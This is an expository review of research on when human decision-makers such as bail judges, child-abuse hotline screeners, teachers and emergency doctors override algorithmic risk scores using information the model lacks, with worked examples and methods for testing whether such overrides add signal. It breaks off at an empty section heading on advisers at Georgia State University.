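# Overriding algorithmic recommendations with information the model does not have

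## What is an override based on information outside the model?

An override is a worker's decision that differs from what an algorithm recommended, or from what its score would dictate. Bail judges often see an algorithm's estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or face a new arrest. Staff on child-abuse hotlines see a risk score for the family in the report, and loan officers, therapists and shop managers work with similar tools. In most of these settings a person makes the decision with advice from the software, an arrangement that *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) describes as still the norm.

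Workers override algorithmic recommendations for many reasons. One is that the worker knows something about the case that is missing from the algorithm's data. Psychologists were already arguing in the 1940s about whether people who depart from a formula for this reason do better than the formula.

A frontline worker here is anyone who decides individual cases, deals directly with the person or the file, and is allowed to depart from the recommendation. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) lists physicians, psychologists, social workers, judges, parole boards and admissions committees. The term excludes the people who build the algorithm and the officials who choose its cut-offs.

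### The parts of a decision

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) gives a notation for bail decisions that carries over to other settings with small changes. The model inputs, X, are the recorded facts from which the algorithm computes its score, such as age or the current charge. Outside information, V, consists of facts relevant to the outcome that the worker has and the algorithm lacks. Angelova and colleagues call it private information and let it vary from judge to judge, since two judges may notice different things about the same defendant. The outcome, Y, equals 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For bail, Y is what the defendant would do if released, so it is also defined for people in jail, although nobody can observe it for them.

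The algorithm turns X into a risk score between 0 and 1. A recommendation also requires a decision threshold, the level of risk above which acting is better than not acting. The threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a needless investigation does 3 units of harm and a missed case of maltreatment does 7. Investigating a report with risk p then does 3(1 − p) units of harm on average, and closing it does 7p, so investigating is better when p exceeds 30%.

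The worker follows the same two steps. She estimates the risk from the score, the recommendation, X and V, then compares her estimate with her own threshold. She overrides the recommendation when her comparison gives a different result from the algorithm's. This can happen because her estimate, her threshold, or both differ from the algorithm's.

Albright stresses the difference between prediction and recommendation, and Kentucky's bail courts show why it matters. Before June 2011, judges there received a predicted risk for each defendant but no recommendation. From that month, they also received a recommendation against money bail for every defendant whose predicted risk was below a cut-off. Judges became more lenient towards those defendants, although the predictions had not changed.

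How much outside information a worker can have depends on how her facts compare with the model's. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, distinguish four possibilities: the two sides have the same facts, one side has everything the other has and more, the two sets partly overlap, or they have nothing in common. Nearly all the older studies gave both sides the same facts or gave the human more. Partial overlap seems more realistic for a modern office, where the software may draw on years of records that nobody has time to read, while the worker may have just learned something by phone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024), a theoretical paper, therefore allows any degree of overlap.

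### Meehl's broken leg

The best-known example of outside information comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As retold in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), an actuarial table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor goes to the cinema on a Friday. An observer knows that the professor has just broken his leg and, like any sensible person, drops the estimate to nearly zero.

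The table omits broken legs because they are so rare that the records behind it may not contain any, and no statistical method can attach a weight to something that never occurs in the data. The observer doesn't need such records because he knows that a broken leg would disrupt anyone's plans for the evening.

Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 paper, "When shall we use our heads instead of the formula?" He argued that when our heads disagree with a formula, we should follow our heads if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. The example is unusually clear because the injury is easy to verify, nobody disputes that it affects a trip to the cinema, and it is almost enough to settle the matter by itself. A caller's hesitation or a neighbour's account of a quarrel has none of these advantages, and later tests of Meehl's argument depend largely on how closely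 such information resembles a broken leg.

### What a score of 20% averages over

A score can be entirely correct and still leave room for an override. A calibrated score is one that matches observed frequencies: among all cases with a score of 20%, the outcome occurs in 20%. But those cases share only their model inputs. They may differ in everything else, and the score is an average over those differences:

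P(Y | X) = Σᵥ P(Y | X, v) · P(v | X)

Among cases with those inputs, the overall risk is the average of the risks at each value v that the outside information could have, weighted by how common each value is.

Suppose a hotline report has a score of 20%. Among reports with the same inputs, a quarter have a risk of 65% and three quarters have a risk of 5%. The average is 0.25 × 65% + 0.75 × 5% = 20%, so the score is right. The threshold is 30%, so based on the score alone, the screener would close the report. She then calls the child's school and learns which kind of report this is. If the risk is 65%, she should override the recommendation and open an investigation. If it is 5%, she closes the report as recommended.

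Following the score on 100 such reports means closing all of them and missing 20 cases of maltreatment, for a loss of 140 units. Acting on the calls means opening 25 investigations, of which about 16 find maltreatment and 9 do not, and missing about 4 cases among the closed reports. This reduces the loss to 52.5 units. The threshold matters as much as the information. At a 15% threshold, the algorithm would recommend investigating all 100 reports, and the calls would justify overriding it to close 75. At a 70% threshold, the calls would not change any decisions.

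Fitting the model better would not close this gap. Recht gives an argument that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. A rule that uses only X must give the same number to every case with the same X, and if the penalty is squared error, the best number is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurs. Here that is 20%, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. Someone who also knows the result of the call can forecast 65% or 5%, depending on the result, and lower the error to 0.0925.

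The psychologist Gordon Allport drew a much stronger conclusion in 1942. He wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending. He is certain to reoffend or certain not to, Allport argued, and full knowledge of the causes would show which. In the formula, enough V would push every risk to 0% or 100%, but workers never have that much. The screener's 65% is still a frequency within a group of reports, though a smaller and more informative group. Grove and Meehl call the choice among such groups a real problem, because the same patient has a different probability in each group he belongs to.

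The formula also shows how little a rare fact like the broken leg improves forecasts overall. If the professor is in plaster one Friday in a thousand, the 90% average hardly changes, and knowing about the plaster improves one forecast in a thousand. The school call improves every forecast and changes a quarter of the decisions. A worker whose only outside information is about true broken legs should therefore override very rarely.

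### Five reasons for the same override

Outside information is one of several reasons to override a recommendation, and the others call for different remedies. In each example below, the screener decides to investigate a hotline report with a score of 20%.

| Reason | What the screener disputes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside information | The risk in this case | The school describes injuries that appear in no record |
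| Different weighing of the inputs | How the recorded facts combine | She thinks two earlier reports should count for more |
| Different goal | The outcome or the threshold | She wants the family to get housing help, whatever the risk of maltreatment |
| Wrong input | A recorded fact | The file has merged two families with the same surname |
| General distrust | The use of an algorithm at all | She pays no attention to scores |

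Overrides that weigh the same information differently have the poorest record. Dawes and colleagues describe research that splits expert judgments into random variation, a part that a simple weighted sum of the inputs can reproduce, and a consistent remainder that one might call intuition. Only the weighted-sum part predicted what later happened. In one study, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no relation to survival time, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings modestly predicted it, which suggests that they had noticed the right features but combined them badly.

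A worker who accepts the score completely may still override the recommendation because her goal differs from the designer's. Angelova and colleagues give the example of a judge who prefers to release more or fewer defendants than the designer's threshold implies. She overrides often but ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does. Data on her predictive skill can't settle whether she is entitled to override for this reason, because that is a question of law and policy.

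A wrong input is similar to outside information, since in both cases the worker has a fact that the algorithm lacks. But when an input is wrong, someone can fix the record and run the score again, because the model already has a field for the correct value. It may have no field for outside information such as the school's description of the injuries.

Researchers have long studied general distrust of algorithms as a separate topic. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it even when it outperformed the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), however, report in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment. People may also make some changes to a forecast more because they want a say than because of any view of the case. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*,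 found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect their willingness.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) usefully separates distrust from knowledge. It treats the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice as one quantity and the general reluctance to take advice as another. Greater ability always helps, but reluctance helps only when the advice is worse than the person's own judgment, and it hurts when the advice is much better.

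### Why a log of overrides rarely shows the reason

A typical log records the score, the recommendation and the decision. All five screeners in the table would therefore have the same entry, with a score of 20%, a recommendation to close and a decision to investigate. V would distinguish them, but by definition it is not in the data. Asking workers to record their reasons helps if they answer candidly, but a screener who dislikes the tool can write "additional information" just as easily as one who has called the school. A real decision may also mix several reasons.

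The outcome of a single case is also weak evidence of whether the decision was justified. When the school call puts the risk at 65%, about one justified investigation in three will still find nothing. The log doesn't record outside information that agrees with the recommendation, which in the worked example means three calls out of four. It also doesn't record cases where a worker had good grounds to override but held back. Such cases are plausible given Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results, which is that a judge who follows a recommendation may expect less of the blame if the defendant is arrested again.

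Using bail data from a large mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues separated judges whose overrides beat the algorithm from judges whose overrides did worse. Both groups overrode at similar rates, at similar levels of risk, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. This suggests that the pattern of a judge's overrides reveals little about whether they reflect useful knowledge or noise. To tell the two apart, the researchers had to compare outcomes at equal release rates.

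### Two expectations about discretion

People who favour discretion think the human decision-maker has facts that no database holds and can use them to correct the algorithm where it goes wrong. Angelova and colleagues describe this as the hope behind keeping a human in charge. In 1990 the business researchers Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended "50% model and 50% manager" because, they argued, managers clearly had more information than the models. There is some support for this in medicine. Dawes and colleagues cite a study in which an intensive-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted better than a standard severity score, though they add that a later version of the score surpassed such judgments. Recht instead defends discretion on the ground that judges and doctors often consider benefits to the individual that no actuarial evaluation counts.

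Sceptics expect discretion to bring back the noise and bias that the model was meant to remove. They mainly cite Grove and Meehl's review of 136 studies that compared human predictions with mechanical ones. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the human was clearly better in 8. In most of the studies, the human had all the formula's data and more. In one study, counsellors with interview notes, personality tests and a meeting with each student forecast college grades no better than an equation with two variables, and they did worse for male students.

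That is strong evidence against the idea that extra information automatically helps. It is weaker evidence about overrides, because most of these studies compared a person working alone with a formula, whereas someone who overrides a formula has already seen its score and departs from it only in some cases. There were few direct tests of this. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces Meehl's description of one, in which counsellors who knew the statistical forecast of a student's grades tended to be less accurate than the forecast, though the result was of borderline significance. Dawes and colleagues found the same pattern in the few settings where researchers had let experts try to improve on a model, and concluded that people should add their extra variables to the model instead.

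Both camps would override the table for a broken leg. They disagree about how often a worker who believes she has found one is right. Meehl held that her confidence could not settle this. Someone has to count how often she is right when she says a case is different, and so "always the actuary will have the final word". In the hotline example, if the screener misreads the calls and in effect picks 25 of the 100 reports at random, she finds 5 cases of maltreatment, opens 20 needless investigations and misses 15 cases. The total loss is 165 units, compared with 140 for following the score. She breaks even when 30% of the reports she opens against the recommendation involve maltreatment, which is the same as the decision threshold.

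## What do frontline workers know that the model does not?

The screener in the hotline example learned something useful by calling a school. To find out what real workers learn this way, researchers have watched and interviewed people who use algorithmic advice in classrooms, in hospitals and at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there have used a risk score called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) since August 2016.

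### How the AFST works in use

The AFST calculates a score from 1 to 20 using hundreds of variables that software pulls from administrative records, including earlier hotline reports, behavioural health records and juvenile probation records. A higher score means a higher risk of future foster care placement.

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes how the county handles a report. When a teacher, relative or other caller phones the hotline, the call screener takes down the allegation, looks up the family's records, sometimes phones other people who know the family, and runs the AFST. The screener then recommends either screening the report in, which opens an investigation, or screening it out. A supervisor reads the case report, the recommendation and the score, and makes the final decision. The supervisor may disagree with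 the screener, the score or both, and can send the report back for more information. To screen out a report with a score of 18 or higher, the supervisor must make a formal override and write down the reasons. The designers added this step partly to make workers stop and reflect.

Supervisors often override these high scores, even though people at the hotline call them mandatory. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) describes the flag as only a default and reports that staff followed it in 61% of cases between December 2016 and November 2018.

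Screeners now see a label instead of a number in some cases (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The label is "high-risk protocol" when the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, and "low-risk protocol" when the score is 1 to 12 and all the children are at least seven. Each label sets a default decision, so an override can go in either direction.

### What the call screeners knew

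Kawakami and colleagues visited the hotline office twice and spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation with the AFST, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions. The workers thought aloud as they decided.

Screeners and supervisors said they override the AFST mainly because of the details of the allegation and its social context. One screener described a family whose high score seemed to come mostly from the father's records. The screener knew that the father was in jail and had no contact with the child. Since nothing else suggested immediate danger, the workers overrode the score.

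In another case the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The model had no information about the visit, and the workers screened the report in.

Other overrides concerned the family's history. Each earlier report to the hotline tends to raise the score, and several screeners attributed some families' high scores to "retaliation reports", in which parents in a dispute repeatedly report each other. One said that in a custody battle these reports eventually raise the score enough to call for an investigation, whatever the latest one alleges. Screeners also suspected that some callers had misread the customs of a family from another culture. In another case, a parent with a criminal record had stayed out of trouble for ten years. The screener saw other signs that the parent had started a new life and decided that the record was irrelevant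 to the child's risk.

The AFST has some information about allegations. Since 2018 its inputs have included a category that the screener picks from a list, such as "Neglect", "Physical Altercation" or "Parent/Child Conflict". But a shouting match over homework and a much more frightening quarrel could both go under "Parent/Child Conflict". The model also has no variable for a person's relationship to the child. One screener gave the example of a father who last saw his son when the boy was three but still counts towards the score when the boy is fifteen.

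Kawakami and colleagues point out that laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice usually give the model all the relevant facts that the person has, and often more. The person can then improve on the model only by using the same facts better, so poor results in these experiments are weak evidence of how well a screener would do after speaking to the family's neighbour.

### Classrooms and hospitals

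Teachers have an even more direct source of outside information because their students are in the room. *Designing for human–AI complementarity in K-12 education* (Holstein and Aleven, 2021) describes Lumilo, smart glasses for teachers whose classes practise maths with AI tutoring software. The glasses show an icon above each student's head, such as a red question mark for a student who is unlikely to master a skill without help from outside the software. Teachers told the designers that they already learned a great deal from students' body language and facial expressions, so the designers chose glasses over a tablet to keep teachers' eyes on the class.

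During a trial lesson, an alert flagged a seventh-grader as possibly off task. The teacher thought this was out of character and asked how the student was feeling. The student had just gone through a break-up, and the teacher offered a day off from maths. In another class, an alert suggested that a student was abusing the software's hints. The student turned out to be colour-blind and couldn't tell the green mark for a correct answer from the red mark for a wrong one.

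In both lessons, the teacher already knew something about the student but learned the decisive fact only by following up on the alert. Workers therefore seek out some of the information the model lacks, and a score can help them decide where to look.

Holstein and Aleven also ran an experiment with 343 students and eight teachers. They randomly assigned 18 classes to a teacher without glasses, a teacher with glasses that showed students' screens but no alerts, or a teacher with the full version, which included alerts. Among the 286 students who attended throughout, those whose teachers had the full version learned more than students in either other group. The teachers with alerts spent more time with students who had started with weaker scores, and these students accounted for the extra gains. This is good evidence that the alerts helped teachers, but the experiment didn't measure how much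 the teachers' own knowledge added, because no group of teachers had to follow the alerts without question.

The hospital studies concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. At Duke University Hospital, a model called Sepsis Watch predicts whether a patient in the emergency department will develop sepsis within four hours. Its inputs include the patient's age and other demographics, earlier illnesses, laboratory results, vital signs and medication. Nurses in another part of the hospital monitor the scores, read the charts of high-risk patients and phone the emergency doctor, but they don't see the patients themselves. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of these nurses and seven doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse did not argue with doctors who were unworried about sepsis, because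 the doctors knew the patient and the nurse was only "looking at a computer screen".

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports similar views from 20 doctors and nurses who used another sepsis model, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Several said that being with the patient gave them visible cues and richer information. An emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". Clinicians at this hospital had asked for alerts they could check, so its version of TREWS sends an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction. This makes alerts less likely to conflict with what clinicians see at the bedside, but it loses some of the early warning that a prediction could provide.

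More recent research suggests such clashes remain common. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a survey published in January 2026, asked trainee doctors about their hospital's sepsis alert and a companion advice tool. Of the 67 who found at least one of the two unhelpful, about three quarters said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review of staff opinions, also lists visible cues and intuition among clinicians' advantages over alert systems, though it cites only one study for this. Clinicians evidently believe being at the bedside gives them an advantage, but none of these studies measured how large it is.

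### Five kinds of outside information

The cases from the three workplaces fall into five kinds. For each kind, it matters whether the worker has a fact that is missing from the model's inputs or is interpreting the same inputs differently, because people who only reweigh those inputs tend to do worse than a formula.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | What the model already has |
|---|---|---|
| Present observation | A doctor sees how ill a patient looks | Vital signs and test results |
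| Meaning of a recorded event | Feuding parents keep reporting each other | The number of earlier reports |
| Causes and motives | A student stops working after a break-up | The student's activity in the software |
| Recent change | A relative comes to visit | Nothing about the visit |
| Knowledge that a record is wrong | The score counts a father who is in jail and out of contact | The father's records |

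**Present observation** seems the safest kind of outside information, since no software at these hospitals monitors the patient's face. But part of what a doctor observes is often in the data. A Sepsis Watch nurse complained that doctors decline to treat patients whose vital signs are stable. Vital signs are among the model's inputs, so its high score already accounted for those stable readings. Only the rest of the doctor's impression, such as the patient's colour or alertness, is information the model does not have.

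A model's score can also reflect the worker's own judgment. One emergency doctor said that an order for blood cultures always brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later, and suspected that the model gave these orders a lot of weight. If so, the doctor's own suspicion of infection was raising the score, and the call would add little to what the doctor already thought. The doctor would be wrong to treat the score as a second opinion.

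Workers' observations may also be accurate but say little about the future. For example, a patient's looking well is stronger evidence against sepsis now than against sepsis later that day. *Tempo* (2025) describes a hospital that introduced two sepsis alerts, one after the other. The first mostly flagged patients whom staff were already monitoring or treating. The second predicted sepsis before it began, and it led to fewer changes in care, perhaps because the patients were stable when it fired and nobody had specified what staff should do next.

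**The meaning of a recorded event** is harder to classify. The AFST has the number of earlier reports, so a screener who thinks the model gives too much weight to repeat reports in general is only reweighing an input. Suppose half the families with a certain history are in custody disputes and have a risk of 10%, while the other half have a risk of 60%. A calibrated model that can't tell them apart gives them all 35%, which already accounts for the disputes. A screener who knows only that feuding parents make many reports should not change that estimate. One who learns from a phone call that this family is in a custody dispute can lower it to 10%, which is enough to close the report if the threshold is 30%. The fact about this family is the information the model lacks, and the general rule about feuding parents helps only when combined with it.

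**Causes and motives** are usually missing from the model's inputs, because records and activity logs show what people did but not why. Workers mostly have to infer them. A screener cannot observe spite, and a spiteful caller may still be telling the truth about a child. Some causes matter more for choosing a response than for making the prediction. The alert about the seventh-grader was probably correct, since the student had stopped working, but the teacher knew about the break-up and could tell that a talk would help more than another equation.

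**Recent change** is the closest match to Meehl's broken leg example. Administrative records take time to accumulate, and a relative's visit may end before it is recorded. The parent with ten clean years is a weaker example, because the records show a decade without a conviction and a developer could include the time since the last offence as an input. If the screener relied only on the dates, the screener was weighing recorded facts differently from the model. The other signs of a new life may have been information the model did not have, depending on where the screener learned of them.

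If a worker knows that **a record is wrong**, the input should be corrected and the case scored again. Hotline workers already experiment with this informally. To see how much one relative contributes to the score, they leave that person out, note the new score, and then put the person back. One screener wanted to be able to remove items from the score. The case of the jailed father is harder to correct, because he really was the child's father. The mistake was to count him as part of the child's life, but the model had no variable for contact, so the screener could only include him fully or leave him out.

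Some facts that a model lacks are already in a database. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) mentions a model that predicts recovery from coma after a cardiac arrest using only recordings of brain activity, while the doctor also has other test results on file. A developer could add those results to the model. Other facts exist only as free text. *From Sentiment to Signal* (Martin-Loeches and Cai, 2026) notes that intensive-care staff record much of their reasoning only in written notes. Many studies have found that the emotional tone of these notes is associated with mortality, but adding tone to a standard severity score improves its ability to rank patients by risk by only about 0.01, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to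 capture clinical judgment easily, though tone is a crude summary of a note.

Holstein and colleagues argue that some of what workers know cannot be recorded, because it loses its context when reduced to a field in a form. For example, the county added allegation categories to the AFST because workers wanted the score to take the allegation into account, but workers still found that the details they cared about did not fit the categories.

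### Immediate safety and removal within two years

The AFST predicts removal from the home within two years, while most of the hotline workers wanted to know whether the child was safe now, so some of their disagreements with its scores had little to do with missing facts. One supervisor complained of high scores for teenagers of 15 or 16 when the only allegation was skipping school. The supervisor said that truancy did not put them in danger and that the rest of the score came from their history with public services.

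In the notation for bail decisions, the worker and the model predict different outcomes, Y, so outside information can be more useful for one prediction than for the other. A relative's weekend visit may matter a lot for a child's safety on Saturday but hardly affect the chance of a removal next year. An override that looks mistaken when judged by removals may have been correct about the danger the worker was assessing. Kawakami and colleagues therefore warn that comparing workers with the AFST on its own target tests the workers on a task they were not doing.

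The designers chose the longer period to make up for screeners' focus on the present. Some workers accepted this in principle but did not know how to combine a two-year risk with an allegation about last night. Others thought long-term risk should not affect a screening decision.

Removal is also an odd measure of risk, because the child protection agency helps cause it. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the county's current web page on the system, describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But a child can suffer harm without being removed, and an agency can remove a child who would have been safe at home. One screener observed that the agency's involvement must increase the risk of removal, since nobody else can remove the child. If that is right, investigating a family because of a high score makes the prediction more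 likely to come true.

### Whether the reasons were real, and whether they were right

Most of this evidence is workers' own accounts of their decisions, which were not always accurate. One screener said that the AFST had never changed a recommendation. During the observation, the same screener switched from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing the score, and explained, "I have to recommend it". The score was high but below the level that triggers the default.

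Workers also had motives that a written explanation might not mention. They knew that an analytics team discussed their override rate at monthly meetings, and some said they had accepted high scores against their own judgment to avoid being accused of not using the tool. Others accepted a score because the override form was tedious. By contrast, a supervisor screened out a report with a score of 13 partly to spare overworked caseworkers. Hospital staff may have similar motives. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a 2026 survey at a hospital in Timișoara, Romania, examines alert fatigue and moral distress as influences on nurses' willingness to override.

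Workers can sincerely believe that the model lacks a piece of information and be mistaken. Many hotline workers did not know which facts the AFST used, so they could not be sure that a detail was missing from the score. Workers may also have lopsided evidence about the model's errors. Emergency doctors at Duke remembered patients who had gone to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch, but several had to ask the researchers for feedback on cases in which the model had detected sepsis that they had missed. People who hear mainly about the model's failures will tend to overrate their own judgment, even if every failure they describe is real.

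The samples were also small and not entirely neutral. Sandhu and colleagues interviewed 15 people, four of whom had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, and the Allegheny cases come from 13 workers in one office. The memorable overrides that people describe in interviews may also differ from the ones they usually make.

The study does not report outcomes for any of the four Allegheny cases. The screener may have been right that the jailed father posed no risk, but the study did not follow the child. To learn whether such overrides are usually right, someone would have to compare many families in which workers discounted an absent parent with similar families in which they did not.

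## How can researchers tell useful outside knowledge from noise?

To judge whether a worker's overrides are usually right, a researcher needs to know how the cases turned out. This is impossible for many cases, because the worker's decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

A court learns whether released defendants come back for their hearings, but not whether detained defendants would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) named this difficulty. In the table below, 100 defendants have the same model inputs, and judges released 60 of them.

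| Judges' decision | Defendants | Missed a court date |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 60 | 6 |
| Detain | 40 | Unknown |

Six of the 60 released defendants, or one in ten, missed a court date. If the judges detained people at random, about 4 of the 40 detained defendants would also have missed one if released. If the judges noticed real warning signs, the number might be 20. The court's records would be the same in both cases, so without further assumptions, a researcher can say only that between 6 and 46 of the 100 defendants would have missed court if the judges had released everyone.

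*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges of this kind for settings where the decision-maker has information that is missing from the data. To get a single answer, it assumes that outcomes are missing at random among people with the same inputs. For bail, this means assuming that judges have no useful outside information or do not act on it, which is what researchers are trying to test.

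Many studies make a similar assumption when they fill in the missing outcomes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. For part of their analysis, they assigned jailed defendants the outcomes of released defendants with similar records. If judges are good at spotting danger that the records miss, this method makes the jailed defendants look safer than they were and the judges look worse. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about what the judges could see. But *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) compares several ways of handling the missing outcomes and finds that the choice of method can affect the results as much as the choice of model, or more. Each method also depends on assumptions that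 nobody can verify.

Court data can partly solve this problem. In New York, the judge who hears a case is largely whoever is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how some of those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. Kleinberg and colleagues found that stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants than the most lenient fifth, which reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing defendants in order of the algorithm's predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. Angelova and colleagues developed related methods to compare judges with an algorithm at equal release rates. These comparisons reveal little about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain.

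### Decisions that change the outcome

At a child-abuse hotline, researchers can follow a family whether or not the screener opens an investigation, but the investigation may change what happens to them. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, therefore distinguish the risk under past decisions from the risk if the screener takes no action.

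Suppose that 40% of families with the same model inputs would return to the hotline within six months if the screener closed the report, and that an investigation lowers this to 10%. If screeners investigate 80 of 100 such families at random and close the reports on the other 20, 8 families from each group return. A model trained on these records gives such families a risk of 16%, although their risk of returning after a screener closes the report is 40%. A screener who overrides the low score and investigates will probably see no further report, so her decision will look needless even if it prevented one.

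Coston and colleagues use the families whose reports screeners closed to estimate the risk of taking no action. To do this, they must assume that the data include every fact that influenced both the decision and the outcome. They call this assumption untestable but perhaps reasonable for child welfare, because the data capture most of what screeners use. The interviews at the Allegheny hotline give some reason to doubt it, since workers there often overrode the score because of details that had no field in the data. The assumption may be good enough for building a better score, but researchers can't use it to test for outside information, because it presumes there is none.

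*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses a general version of the problem, in which an observer sees a decision-maker's choices, an adviser's recommendations and the results of the choices. If both parties act on their best information, the observer can't determine whether following the adviser would have been better. Some tests can identify the better-informed party if the two choose simultaneously and each is trying to win the test. But when there are two options, Babichenko proves that no such test based on average scores can guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, which is no better than choosing at random. If managers rank staff by a score for their overrides, staff may therefore make worse decisions as they try to look well informed.

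### Removing everything the records leave out

Researchers can test whether outside knowledge is useful by removing it and seeing whether decisions get worse. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model, which they call the predicted judge, to predict from the recorded facts alone whether a judge would release a defendant. When a real judge departs from its prediction, something unrecorded must have influenced her. If these unrecorded influences are usually useful information, real judges should make better decisions than the predicted judge.

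The real judges did much worse than the predicted judge, the model of their own decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the unrecorded influences, which might include a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, "create noise, not signal". This is good evidence that those influences make decisions worse overall, but a judge may still learn something valuable in one case and be swayed by a bad mood in ten others. The predicted judge would then perform better even though the real judge sometimes knew something important. Finding that knowledge requires a test that can detect a little signal among a lot of noise.

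### Swapping decisions between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed such a test. It has four steps:

1. Pair up cases with identical model inputs, or inputs as similar as possible.
2. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the experts' two decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the errors in the resulting data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and calculate how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

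Suppose a screener receives two reports with the same inputs, investigates one and closes the other. Maltreatment is later found only in the family she investigated. Swapping her decisions would turn two correct decisions into two errors. If she had made the same decision on both reports, or if both families had the same outcome, the swap would not change the number of errors.

One such pair could be luck, but over many pairs, helpful and harmful swaps should be about equally common if the screener's decisions depend only on the inputs and chance. The test's null hypothesis is that the decision and the outcome are independent given X. If the real decisions perform better than nearly all the swapped versions, the screener has distinguished between cases that any algorithm with those inputs would treat the same.

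Experts can pass this test and still predict worse than an algorithm. Alur and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded number, an unrecorded number and random noise. The expert notices only whether each number is positive or negative. An algorithm that uses the exact recorded number may be much more accurate, but the expert still knows something about the unrecorded one.

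### Emergency doctors and the bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score uses nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure, haemoglobin and fainting, to estimate the danger. It does not include the use of blood thinners, which can make bleeding worse, but a doctor can ask about them.

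A patient had an adverse outcome if they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return to hospital within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with two simple rules based on the score.

| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients with an adverse outcome who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
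| Doctors' judgment | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Admitting everyone with a score above 1 caught almost as many dangerous cases as the doctors did, with fewer needless admissions. A hospital that looked only at these figures might conclude that the doctors added nothing.

The swap test, by contrast, showed that the doctors distinguished between some patients whom the score treats as identical. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the doctors' decisions would have increased the number of errors in 42 pairs and reduced it in 2. The real decisions had fewer errors than any of the 1,000 swapped versions of the data.

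The other 956 pairs provided no evidence either way, often because the doctors had admitted both patients. The test therefore shows that the doctors had some extra information, but not that it mattered for most patients or that it was impossible to record. A developer could add blood thinner use to the score, at least for patients whose medication is on file.

Missing outcomes are less of a problem here than in bail cases. A specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides whether an admitted patient needs a procedure, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. But Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that affect the outcome. If specialists perform some urgent procedures only because the patient is already in the hospital, admission makes an adverse outcome more likely, and the emergency doctor will seem to have foreseen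 it.

The test is also harder to use when a model has many inputs. The AFST has hundreds, so few families would match on all of them. Researchers could instead match families on the score, which would test whether screeners add anything to it. But a screener with no outside knowledge would also pass if they weighed the recorded facts better than the model.

### Advisers at Georgia State University

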